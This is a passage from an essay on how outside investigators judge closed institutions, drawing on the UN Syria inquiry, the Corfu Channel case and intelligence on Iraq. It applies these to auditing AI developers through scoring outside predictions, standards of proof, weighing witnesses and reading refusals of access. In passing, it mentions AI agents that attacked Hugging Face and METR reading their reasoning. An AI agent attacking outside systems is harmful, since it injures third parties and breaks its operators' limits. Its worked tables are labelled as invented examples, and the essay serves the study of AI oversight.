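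Armed groups opened the prisons in the first days of December. Within two weeks, commission investigators had visited Sednaya prison and Branch 235, a military intelligence centre in Damascus (UN Human Rights Office, *UN Commission of Inquiry team visits Syria, welcomes encouraging signs*, 2024). Branch 235 was one of the places where former detainees had described torture. Investigators also visited several mass graves in December and January (UN Geneva, 2025). Years earlier, satellite images and a gravedigger's testimony had pointed to one of the largest known sites, at Qutayfa.

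So far the central findings about detention and torture have held up. This confirms them less strongly than it may seem, because the commission is largely checking its own work, and investigators who expect to see a torture centre are unlikely to overlook the signs. An independent team could test the findings more strictly by comparing the outside reports with the captured files, branch by branch.

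At least one widespread belief about Sednaya turned out to be false. As the prison opened, families heard that thousands of people were still trapped in secret underground cells. The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, searched the building with dogs and sensors and found no hidden cells.

The number of victims remains unknown. In 2021 the commission said that tens of thousands of detainees were still missing, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria* (2021). After the government fell, the commission estimated in its report to the UN Human Rights Council (2025) that the fate of over 100,000 disappeared people was unclear, and said that files in government buildings would be vital for tracing them. In July 2026, nineteen months after the prisons opened, it was still urging the new government to trace thousands of people, according to UN News' *UN Syria inquiry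 presses for answers on missing detainees after wide-ranging visit* (2026).

### What outsiders got right

Outsiders were most accurate about practices that many people had experienced. Hundreds of Syrians could describe torture firsthand, and each could be wrong about some details without affecting the overall finding. Soviet refugees likewise knew how factories and camps worked because they had spent years in them.

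Outside findings were less accurate on quantities. A prisoner can count the people in a cell, but estimating a national total means multiplying that count by numbers that no prisoner knows, so having more witnesses does not help much. Timasheff and Jasny came closer because they started from national records, although such methods also depend on assumptions. Outsiders overestimated the computing power behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models even though they had reasonable figures for whole data centres.

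Secret programmes were the hardest to assess from outside. Very few Iraqis knew the truth, and intelligence agencies missed a weapons programme in 1990, then reported one in 2002 that did not exist. They probably made the second mistake partly because they were determined not to repeat the first.

This pattern makes sense, but three countries are too few to establish it, and they are not a random sample. They were included because outside claims about them could later be checked, whereas most claims about North Korea's camps can't be checked until the country opens. Iraq is also famous because the outsiders were wrong, since governments rarely appoint a commission to study a correct estimate. And American intelligence agencies, Cold War historians and UN investigators had such different aims and standards that some of the differences in accuracy may be due to the investigators rather than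 the subjects they studied.

### Scoring outside assessments of AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for an AI developer, in which outsiders record their conclusions and someone with access later scores them. In the closest cases, the comparison happened by accident. Microsoft's records confirmed what Kokotajlo had said about the test in India. METR's investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, disagreed with the outside account of why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. These cases are known because somebody happened to have a reason to check, so they can't be used to estimate how often outsiders are right.

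A deliberate test would require fairly few resources. Before a developer admits an auditor, outside researchers would write down specific predictions, each with a probability, and deposit them with a third party. The auditor would agree to answer the same questions without first seeing the predictions. The third party would then compare the predictions with the auditor's answers.

A common way to score a yes-or-no prediction is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. An invented example shows how it works:

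| Question | Outsiders' probability of yes | Auditor's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company run every safety test it had promised before its spring release? | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Did a manager overrule a written safety objection? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Is its best internal model more capable than its public one? | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |
| Was an important safeguard off for any customers for over a month? | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

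The outsiders leaned the right way on three questions out of four, but their average score is 0.27, slightly worse than guessing 50% throughout. Their confident wrong answer about the safeguard hurt their score more than the other three answers helped it. Penalizing confident errors this heavily is the right incentive, given that the agencies' biggest fault in Iraq was failing to say how unsure they were.

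Outsiders could estimate a quantity, such as the number of chips a developer used to train a model, by giving a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If far fewer than 90% of their ranges contain the true value, the outsiders are overconfident.

The outsiders' score means little without a baseline, so the organisers could ask a second group to make the same predictions using only the developer's public statements. If that group does just as well, interviewing former employees and studying satellite images added nothing, at least for those questions. Scoring each kind of question separately would show whether outsiders do better on common practices than on secret decisions, as the cases of Syria and Iraq suggest.

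A single audit would not be enough to measure how accurate outsiders are. Suppose they answer 20 questions and have an 80% chance of being right on each. They would usually get 13 to 19 right, but someone with a 65% chance on each question would average 13. Telling the two apart reliably would take perhaps a hundred questions, preferably about several companies, because answers about the same company tend to be right or wrong together.

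Redaction could also distort the result. If a developer lets the auditor publish only reassuring answers, pessimistic outsiders will look less accurate than they are. The auditor could avoid this by giving all the answers to the third party in confidence and letting it publish only the average score. An average over 20 questions reveals very little about any one answer, so the developer would have a weak case for objecting. If the developer still withholds some answers, the third party should report how many.

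Outsiders can also use court cases to test their predictions, by recording them before a judge unseals the exhibits. In the copyright case against OpenAI, for instance, they could predict how often the publishers' experts will find copied articles in the 20 million conversations. But they can test only predictions about questions the parties are disputing, and many cases settle before the documents come out.

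The audits that six companies have promised the White House would be a good place to start comparing outsiders' predictions with what auditors find. Outsiders can record their predictions without anyone's permission, but they have to do so before the auditors begin to report.

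## Combining sources and stating how sure one is

An outsider who gives a prediction a 60% probability has weighed several imperfect sources against each other. An auditor has to do the same for a finding, and also has to choose a standard of proof, which is how likely the finding must be to be true before the auditor publishes it.

### From suspicion to certainty

Criminal courts convict only when the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. UN commissions do not decide guilt, so they settle for less. OHCHR's *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions on International Human Rights* (2015) gives examples of the standards they have chosen:

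| Standard | Meaning | Where commissions used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material tends to show it | Darfur (2004), Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009), for individual suspects; Democratic Republic of the Congo (2008), for incidents |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A prudent person would have reason to believe it | Syria (from 2011), North Korea (2013) |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Gaza flotilla (2010), Libya (2011) |
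| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative remains | None; criminal courts use it |

Only the balance of probabilities translates easily into a number (over 50%). A finding on reasonable grounds could be above or below 50%. Even the label "balance of probabilities" can mislead. The table lists the mission on Israel's interception of aid ships bound for Gaza in 2010 under that standard, but its members also wanted to have "felt sure of their conclusions", and English judges tell juries to be "sure" before they convict. Aksenova and Bergsmo (2015), in *Defining the Purposes, Mandates and Outcomes of Fact-Finding Commissions*, observe that many missions do not elaborate on their standard.

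The right standard depends on what happens after the finding. If a false finding and a missed violation each have a cost, it makes sense to publish when the probability exceeds:

threshold = cost of a false finding / (cost of a false finding + cost of a missed violation)

If a finding would only start an inquiry, and missing a real violation is four times as bad as holding a needless inquiry, the threshold is a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, probability that the violation occurred. If the finding would end someone's career, and a false accusation is nine times as bad as missing a real violation, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the difference in thresholds explains why the same evidence can justify an inquiry but not a verdict.

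The International Criminal Court works this way, requiring stronger proof at each stage of a case. Its prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis" to open an investigation, "reasonable grounds to believe" for an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to bring a suspect to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. The Darfur commission named suspects on the lowest standard in the table, which was defensible because it kept the names in a sealed file for a prosecutor. In another example, from Aksenova and Bergsmo, the findings of a short UN mission on Syria in 2011 led to the much longer commission of inquiry, which also had the task of identifying those responsible.

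### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In its first case, the International Court of Justice (1949), which settles disputes between states, took the view that investigators should not demand less certainty just because a lack of access makes it harder to reach.

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines in collusion with Albania. Its main witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers, which left port a few days before the explosions and returned a few days after. The Court sent two experts to the port. It held that a charge "of such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than this evidence gave. Even if Kovacic was right about what he saw, this did not prove where the mines ended up, and the Court treated what other people had told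 him as mere allegation.

Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove this knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But because such control often prevents the injured state from getting direct proof, the Court said that state should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

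Britain's evidence met that test. Albania had been watching the channel closely enough to fire its coastal guns towards British cruisers in May 1946. When the British navy swept the channel that November and found the minefield, Albania protested about the ships but not the mines. It also did not investigate, although Greece had appointed a commission immediately after the explosions.

The physical evidence supported the same conclusion. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. To test whether lookouts could have missed this, the Court's experts sent out a blacked-out boat on a moonless night. Observers on the coast heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570. Although the Court never established who laid the mines, it concluded that Albania had known about the minelaying and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

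If a developer keeps an auditor from its records, the auditor is in much the same position as Britain, although the judgment concerns states and the comparison is an inference. The auditor can rely more on indirect evidence but should not claim more certainty than that evidence allows. If it supports only the lesser of two charges, the auditor should publish only that one. For instance, evidence that a developer knew about a failed safeguard does not show that it disabled the safeguard on purpose.

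### Adding up the witnesses

An auditor can calculate how much each source should change their mind. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a lab skipped a required safety test, and a former employee then says that it did. Her claim could be false, so the auditor has to compare how likely she would be to make it if the lab had skipped the test and if it had not. If those chances are 60% and 20%, her claim is three times as likely if the lab skipped the test.

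The arithmetic is easiest with odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a lab skipped a test, which is odds of 3 to 7. If a witness says the lab skipped it, and this account is three times as likely if the lab did skip it than if it didn't, the odds become 9 to 7, or 56%. If a second witness independently gives an equally reliable account, the odds become 27 to 7, or 79%. If the second witness only repeats what the first told her, her account is just as likely whether or not the lab skipped the test, so the probability stays at 56%.

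| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Chance that the lab skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30% |
| One witness | 3 | 56% |
| Another witness, independent | 3 | 79% |
| Another witness, who has an even chance of being a repeater | 1.33 | 63% |
| Another witness, certainly a repeater | 1 | 56% |

The fourth row may be surprising, because 63% is much closer to 56% than to 79%. An even chance of copying removes well over half of what the second witness could have added, because a repeater would tell the story whether or not the lab had skipped the test. The auditor would therefore hear it from this witness 80% of the time if the lab had skipped the test (half of 60% plus half of 100%) and 60% of the time if it had not, a ratio of only 1.33.

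A record can raise an auditor's confidence more than another witness would. A third independent witness would raise the 79% to 92%. Suppose the auditor instead sees a log with an entry for every required test except this one, and thinks such a gap is ten times as likely if the lab skipped the test as if it ran it. That would raise the 79% to 97%.

The result also depends on the starting figure. A reader who initially put the chance of a skipped test at only 10% would put it at 50% after two independent witnesses. An auditor should publish how strong it thinks the evidence is along with its conclusion, so that readers who start from a different figure can calculate their own result. The multipliers are rough judgements, so nobody should treat a result of 79% as more accurate than "probably". The method is useful mainly because the auditor has to say whether the witnesses are independent.

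### Tracing a claim to its origin

Separate teams of investigators can collect the same testimony without realising it. After the Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, many organisations sent teams to the camps around Cox's Bazar, usually for one or two weeks. Many of the early reports described events in the same three to five areas. Eva Buzo, quoted in *Limitations of Using Fact-Finding Reports in Criminal Proceedings* (Jacobs, 2020), explains that the teams hired local fixers from one small pool, some of whom waited for foreigners at the airport, and that these fixers took them to victims. Ten reports that agreed might therefore have rested on the testimony of the same few dozen people.

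Satellite images of hundreds of burned villages, which did not depend on any fixer, supported the general picture in the refugees' accounts. But there was less testimony behind the reports than their number suggested, and places the fixers did not know well got less attention.

The most useful precaution is to note beside each claim who saw the event or made the record. For an AI developer, this will often show that there are considerably fewer independent sources than there seemed to be, because a system card and an outside review that relied on the company's figures may both depend on one spreadsheet.

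Jacobs also recommends asking how each person became a witness, including who contacted her and whether anyone coached her or promised her something. Two former employees who found the auditor through the same campaign group may still be telling the truth, but the group may have chosen them because their stories matched.

Shared mistakes are another clue that sources are not independent. Two witnesses who give the correct date for a release meeting may both remember it, but if they give the same wrong date, one probably learned it from the other, or both read the same inaccurate article.

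Sources with opposed interests are especially valuable when they agree. An engineer who resigned in protest and the manager who overruled her have little reason to invent the same meeting. A developer and the cloud company that bills it for computing would also have trouble keeping a false story consistent, because a figure that makes one look good may cost the other money. North Korea's government unintentionally corroborated parts of Shin Dong-hyuk's story. Opponents who agree can still both be wrong, however, if they believe the same mistaken document.

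Auditors can share errors too. Two evaluators who use the same AI model to grade transcripts will tend to miss the same misconduct. Brundage and colleagues would require several teams "with no shared dependencies" at the highest of their four levels of audit.

### Reading a refusal

The Court in the Corfu case drew a conclusion from Albania's failure to protest, because a government that discovered someone else's mines in its waters would normally have done so. Investigators are often tempted to draw conclusions from a refusal of access in the same way. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when such inferences are justified for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it.

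Imagine five developers that ran 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the safety tests they had promised. If all of them stay silent, the public will assume that each ran about 60%, the average. The two best developers can improve their reputations by publishing their records, so they do. The average among the silent three is now 40%, which gives the developer at 60% a reason to publish. That leaves two with an average of 30%, so the one at 40% publishes as well. Only the worst developer stays silent, and the public can infer from its silence that its record is the worst.

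The result changes if publishing harms the developer. Suppose opening the records would reveal trade secrets, which hurts a developer as much as losing 25 points of reputation. The top two still publish. The developer at 60% stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 35, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent with the bottom two. If the loss is 35 points, only the best developer publishes, and the average among the silent four is 50%, so learning that a developer is silent lowers the estimate for it only slightly.

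Security and privacy can justify secrecy, as can commercial interests. Legal risk is a more ambiguous excuse. A cautious lawyer may advise against showing anything to anyone, because a document that an auditor reads may later turn up in a lawsuit, but a company also has more to fear from a lawsuit if its documents are bad.

The argument also assumes that the developer has the information. A company that never measured how often its safeguards fail cannot publish the rate, and its silence might reflect ignorance instead of bad results. Ignorance is not an excuse if the company promised to run the test, because having no result would itself break that promise.

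Finally, the public has to know that someone asked, which the silent exits allowed in METR's pilot would have prevented.

Many of these objections weaken if the auditor offers a safe way to answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that the team cannot see. For private conversations, an auditor could ask for a count instead of the text. Some techniques are still immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use. A developer may therefore have a good reason to refuse to put its best model on such hardware.

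So what the developer refused matters a great deal. Suppose the lab that had a 30% chance of having skipped a test, before any witness came forward, admits no outside auditors. Perhaps 90% of labs that had skipped the test would have such a policy, but so might 60% of labs that had not. The refusal then multiplies the odds that the lab skipped the test by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 39%. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors when it had no stockpile to hide, which is a reason not to read more into a general refusal.

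Now suppose the lab admits auditors but will not show them the log entry for this one test, even on its own screen with everything else covered. If 80% of labs that had skipped the test would refuse this, and only 10% of the others, the odds that this lab skipped it rise eightfold and the probability reaches 77%. These percentages are invented, and an auditor would have to defend its own. The auditor should also check when the lab adopted its policy, since a rule that predates the disputed release is less suspicious than one that followed it.

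Brundage and colleagues would count an unjustified refusal against a company, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. The two financial auditing standards they cite as precedents are milder. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, rather than declaring the accounts false. This is a sensible default for AI auditors too, because after most refusals the strongest statement they can defend is "we could not confirm that the company ran the test."

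### What each level of assurance allows an auditor to claim

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 link an auditor's access to the conclusions it can draw. They give an example of a conclusion for each level, and very uncertain estimates of the cost:

| Level | Access | Example of a permitted claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of the model, with the option of switching off its filters; written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
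| 2, moderate | Samples of logs, computing records, past incidents; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this model | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Any system, decision or relevant member of staff, over several years | The company carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
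| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, tests on samples of the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

These assurance levels mainly describe how thoroughly the auditor looked and how much it had to take on trust, whereas the UN's standards of proof set how sure an investigator must be of a particular claim. It would therefore be a mistake to match level 1 with reasonable suspicion or level 4 with proof beyond reasonable doubt.

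If a model writes a working cyberattack during a three-week test at level 1, there is no reasonable doubt that it can do so. The same test is much weaker evidence of safety if it finds nothing. UN commissions usually try to establish that something happened, but a developer usually wants an auditor to confirm that nothing did, and that claim depends heavily on how good the search was.

In the example of the skipped test, suppose a level 1 audit would notice the omission only 20% of the time, and a level 3 audit 95% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the company skipped the test falls from 30% to 26% after a level 1 audit, or to 2% after a level 3 audit. Both auditors could truthfully write "we found no evidence that the company skipped the test", so readers learn very little from that sentence unless the report also says how likely the audit was to find such evidence.

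The other difference is how much the investigator trusts the party being investigated. An auditor at level 1 takes the company's statements largely at face value, while a commission that cannot enter a country may see even less but does not take the government's word for anything important. The commission's finding, on reasonable grounds, that abuses took place may therefore be better founded than a level 1 audit's statement that all is well. An audit report should state both the level of assurance and the standard of proof for each finding.

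### A model finding

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to set out their scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, along with any limits on access. OHCHR wants commissions to explain their standard of proof. The following finding about an invented developer combines these requirements with an explicit probability and a list of what would change it:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer released its spring model on 4 March without running a cyberattack test that its published safety framework required. |
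| Not claimed | The auditors make no finding about who made this decision, whether it was deliberate or whether the model is dangerous. |
| Standard and level | Balance of probabilities; assurance level 1. |
| Sources | Two former employees with first-hand knowledge, from different teams, whom the auditors interviewed separately; the published framework. The auditors found no sign that either had learned of the omission from the other. |
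| Access refused | The auditors asked to see the log entry for this test on the company's premises, without taking a copy. The company refused and cited a pending lawsuit. |
| Redactions | The company removed one paragraph about how the test works. The finding does not depend on it. |
| Confidence | About 80% to 90%. |
| What would change it | A test result from before 4 March would reverse the finding. Evidence that one witness was repeating the other's account would lower the confidence to between 55% and 70%. |
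| Company's reply | The company says that a contractor ran the test. It has not named the contractor or supplied a result. |

The confidence range comes from the earlier calculation. The two witnesses bring the probability that the company skipped the test to 79%. A reader who thinks the lawsuit fully explains the refusal can keep that figure. A reader who thinks a company that skipped the test would be twice as likely to refuse as one that ran it would raise the figure to 89%. If the company later names the contractor, the auditors can ask the contractor and revise the number.

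The row on redactions follows METR's practice of disclosing whether a finding depended on material the developer removed. The row on what the auditors do not claim may be just as important, because a journalist might otherwise report "skipped a test" as "hid a dangerous model". The Court in the Corfu case set a good example by stating plainly that it was still unknown who had laid the mines.

### The developer's reply and the risk of unfair accusation

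Auditors should show a developer their findings before publication, if only because the developer may know that a finding is wrong. According to OHCHR, UN commissions have often given the state concerned a copy of their report a few days before release, mainly so that it can prepare for the discussion. In a few cases they sent an unedited report and asked for comments by a deadline. Some states received no advance copy, especially if they had not cooperated. Commissions usually include a government's answers in the relevant parts of the report, and sometimes attach the correspondence.

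A few days is too short for a company to search its records. Two weeks might be reasonable for a single finding, with an extension if the company shows it needs one. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct errors and supply missing evidence at set points in the audit, and would record any objections and how the auditors dealt with them. The number of rounds should be limited.

Asking the company to reply can endanger witnesses, because the details it needs to answer properly may reveal who talked. The auditors could send the claim without the testimony and ask for the log entry that would disprove it. They should also contact anyone the finding implicates who is not a party to the audit, such as the contractor in the example. Yugoslavia was in that position in the Corfu case. It took no part in the proceedings but let Albania submit some Yugoslav documents. The Court admitted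 them with reservations and in the end did not need to rule on their value.

Even with a right of reply, a low standard of proof will produce some false accusations. If an auditor publishes twenty findings, each with a 60% chance of being right, about eight will be wrong, compared with about two at 90%. A commission that accuses an army of burning villages can get a detail wrong without ruining an innocent person, but a false finding about "the head of the safety team" at a developer could do so, because the title identifies one employee.

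Jacobs is also concerned that courts adopt fact-finders' reports without showing how they assessed the reports' reliability. In 2019, when the International Criminal Court's prosecutor asked to investigate crimes against the Rohingya, nearly 500 of the request's 775 footnotes cited reports by fact-finding bodies or civil society groups. To Jacobs, the judges who approved the request seemed to take findings in those reports at face value, though some of the investigators had little or no access to the places concerned. Judges in other cases have visited the scene of an alleged event and found that the terrain made the event impossible.

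The judges were only deciding whether to allow an investigation, so relying on such reports was less serious than it would have been at a trial. But The Gambia relied extensively on UN reports when it sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, where a judgment could hold the state responsible. Judges sometimes object to this kind of evidence. In 2013 the International Criminal Court postponed its decision on the charges against Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, because the prosecutor had relied heavily on press articles and reports by non-governmental organisations. The judges said these could not replace a proper investigation. The court acquitted Gbagbo in 2019.

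It would be better to match the standard of proof to the audience than to raise it for every finding. If every finding required near certainty, developers could block findings by refusing to show their logs, which would reward them for withholding evidence. An auditor with one credible witness, and so a probability of about 56%, can take the matter privately to the company's board or to a regulator that can demand the log. With two independent witnesses, it can publish a finding about the company, clearly labelled as probable. It should name an individual as responsible only on much stronger evidence, preferably including a document, and after that person has had a chance to answer.
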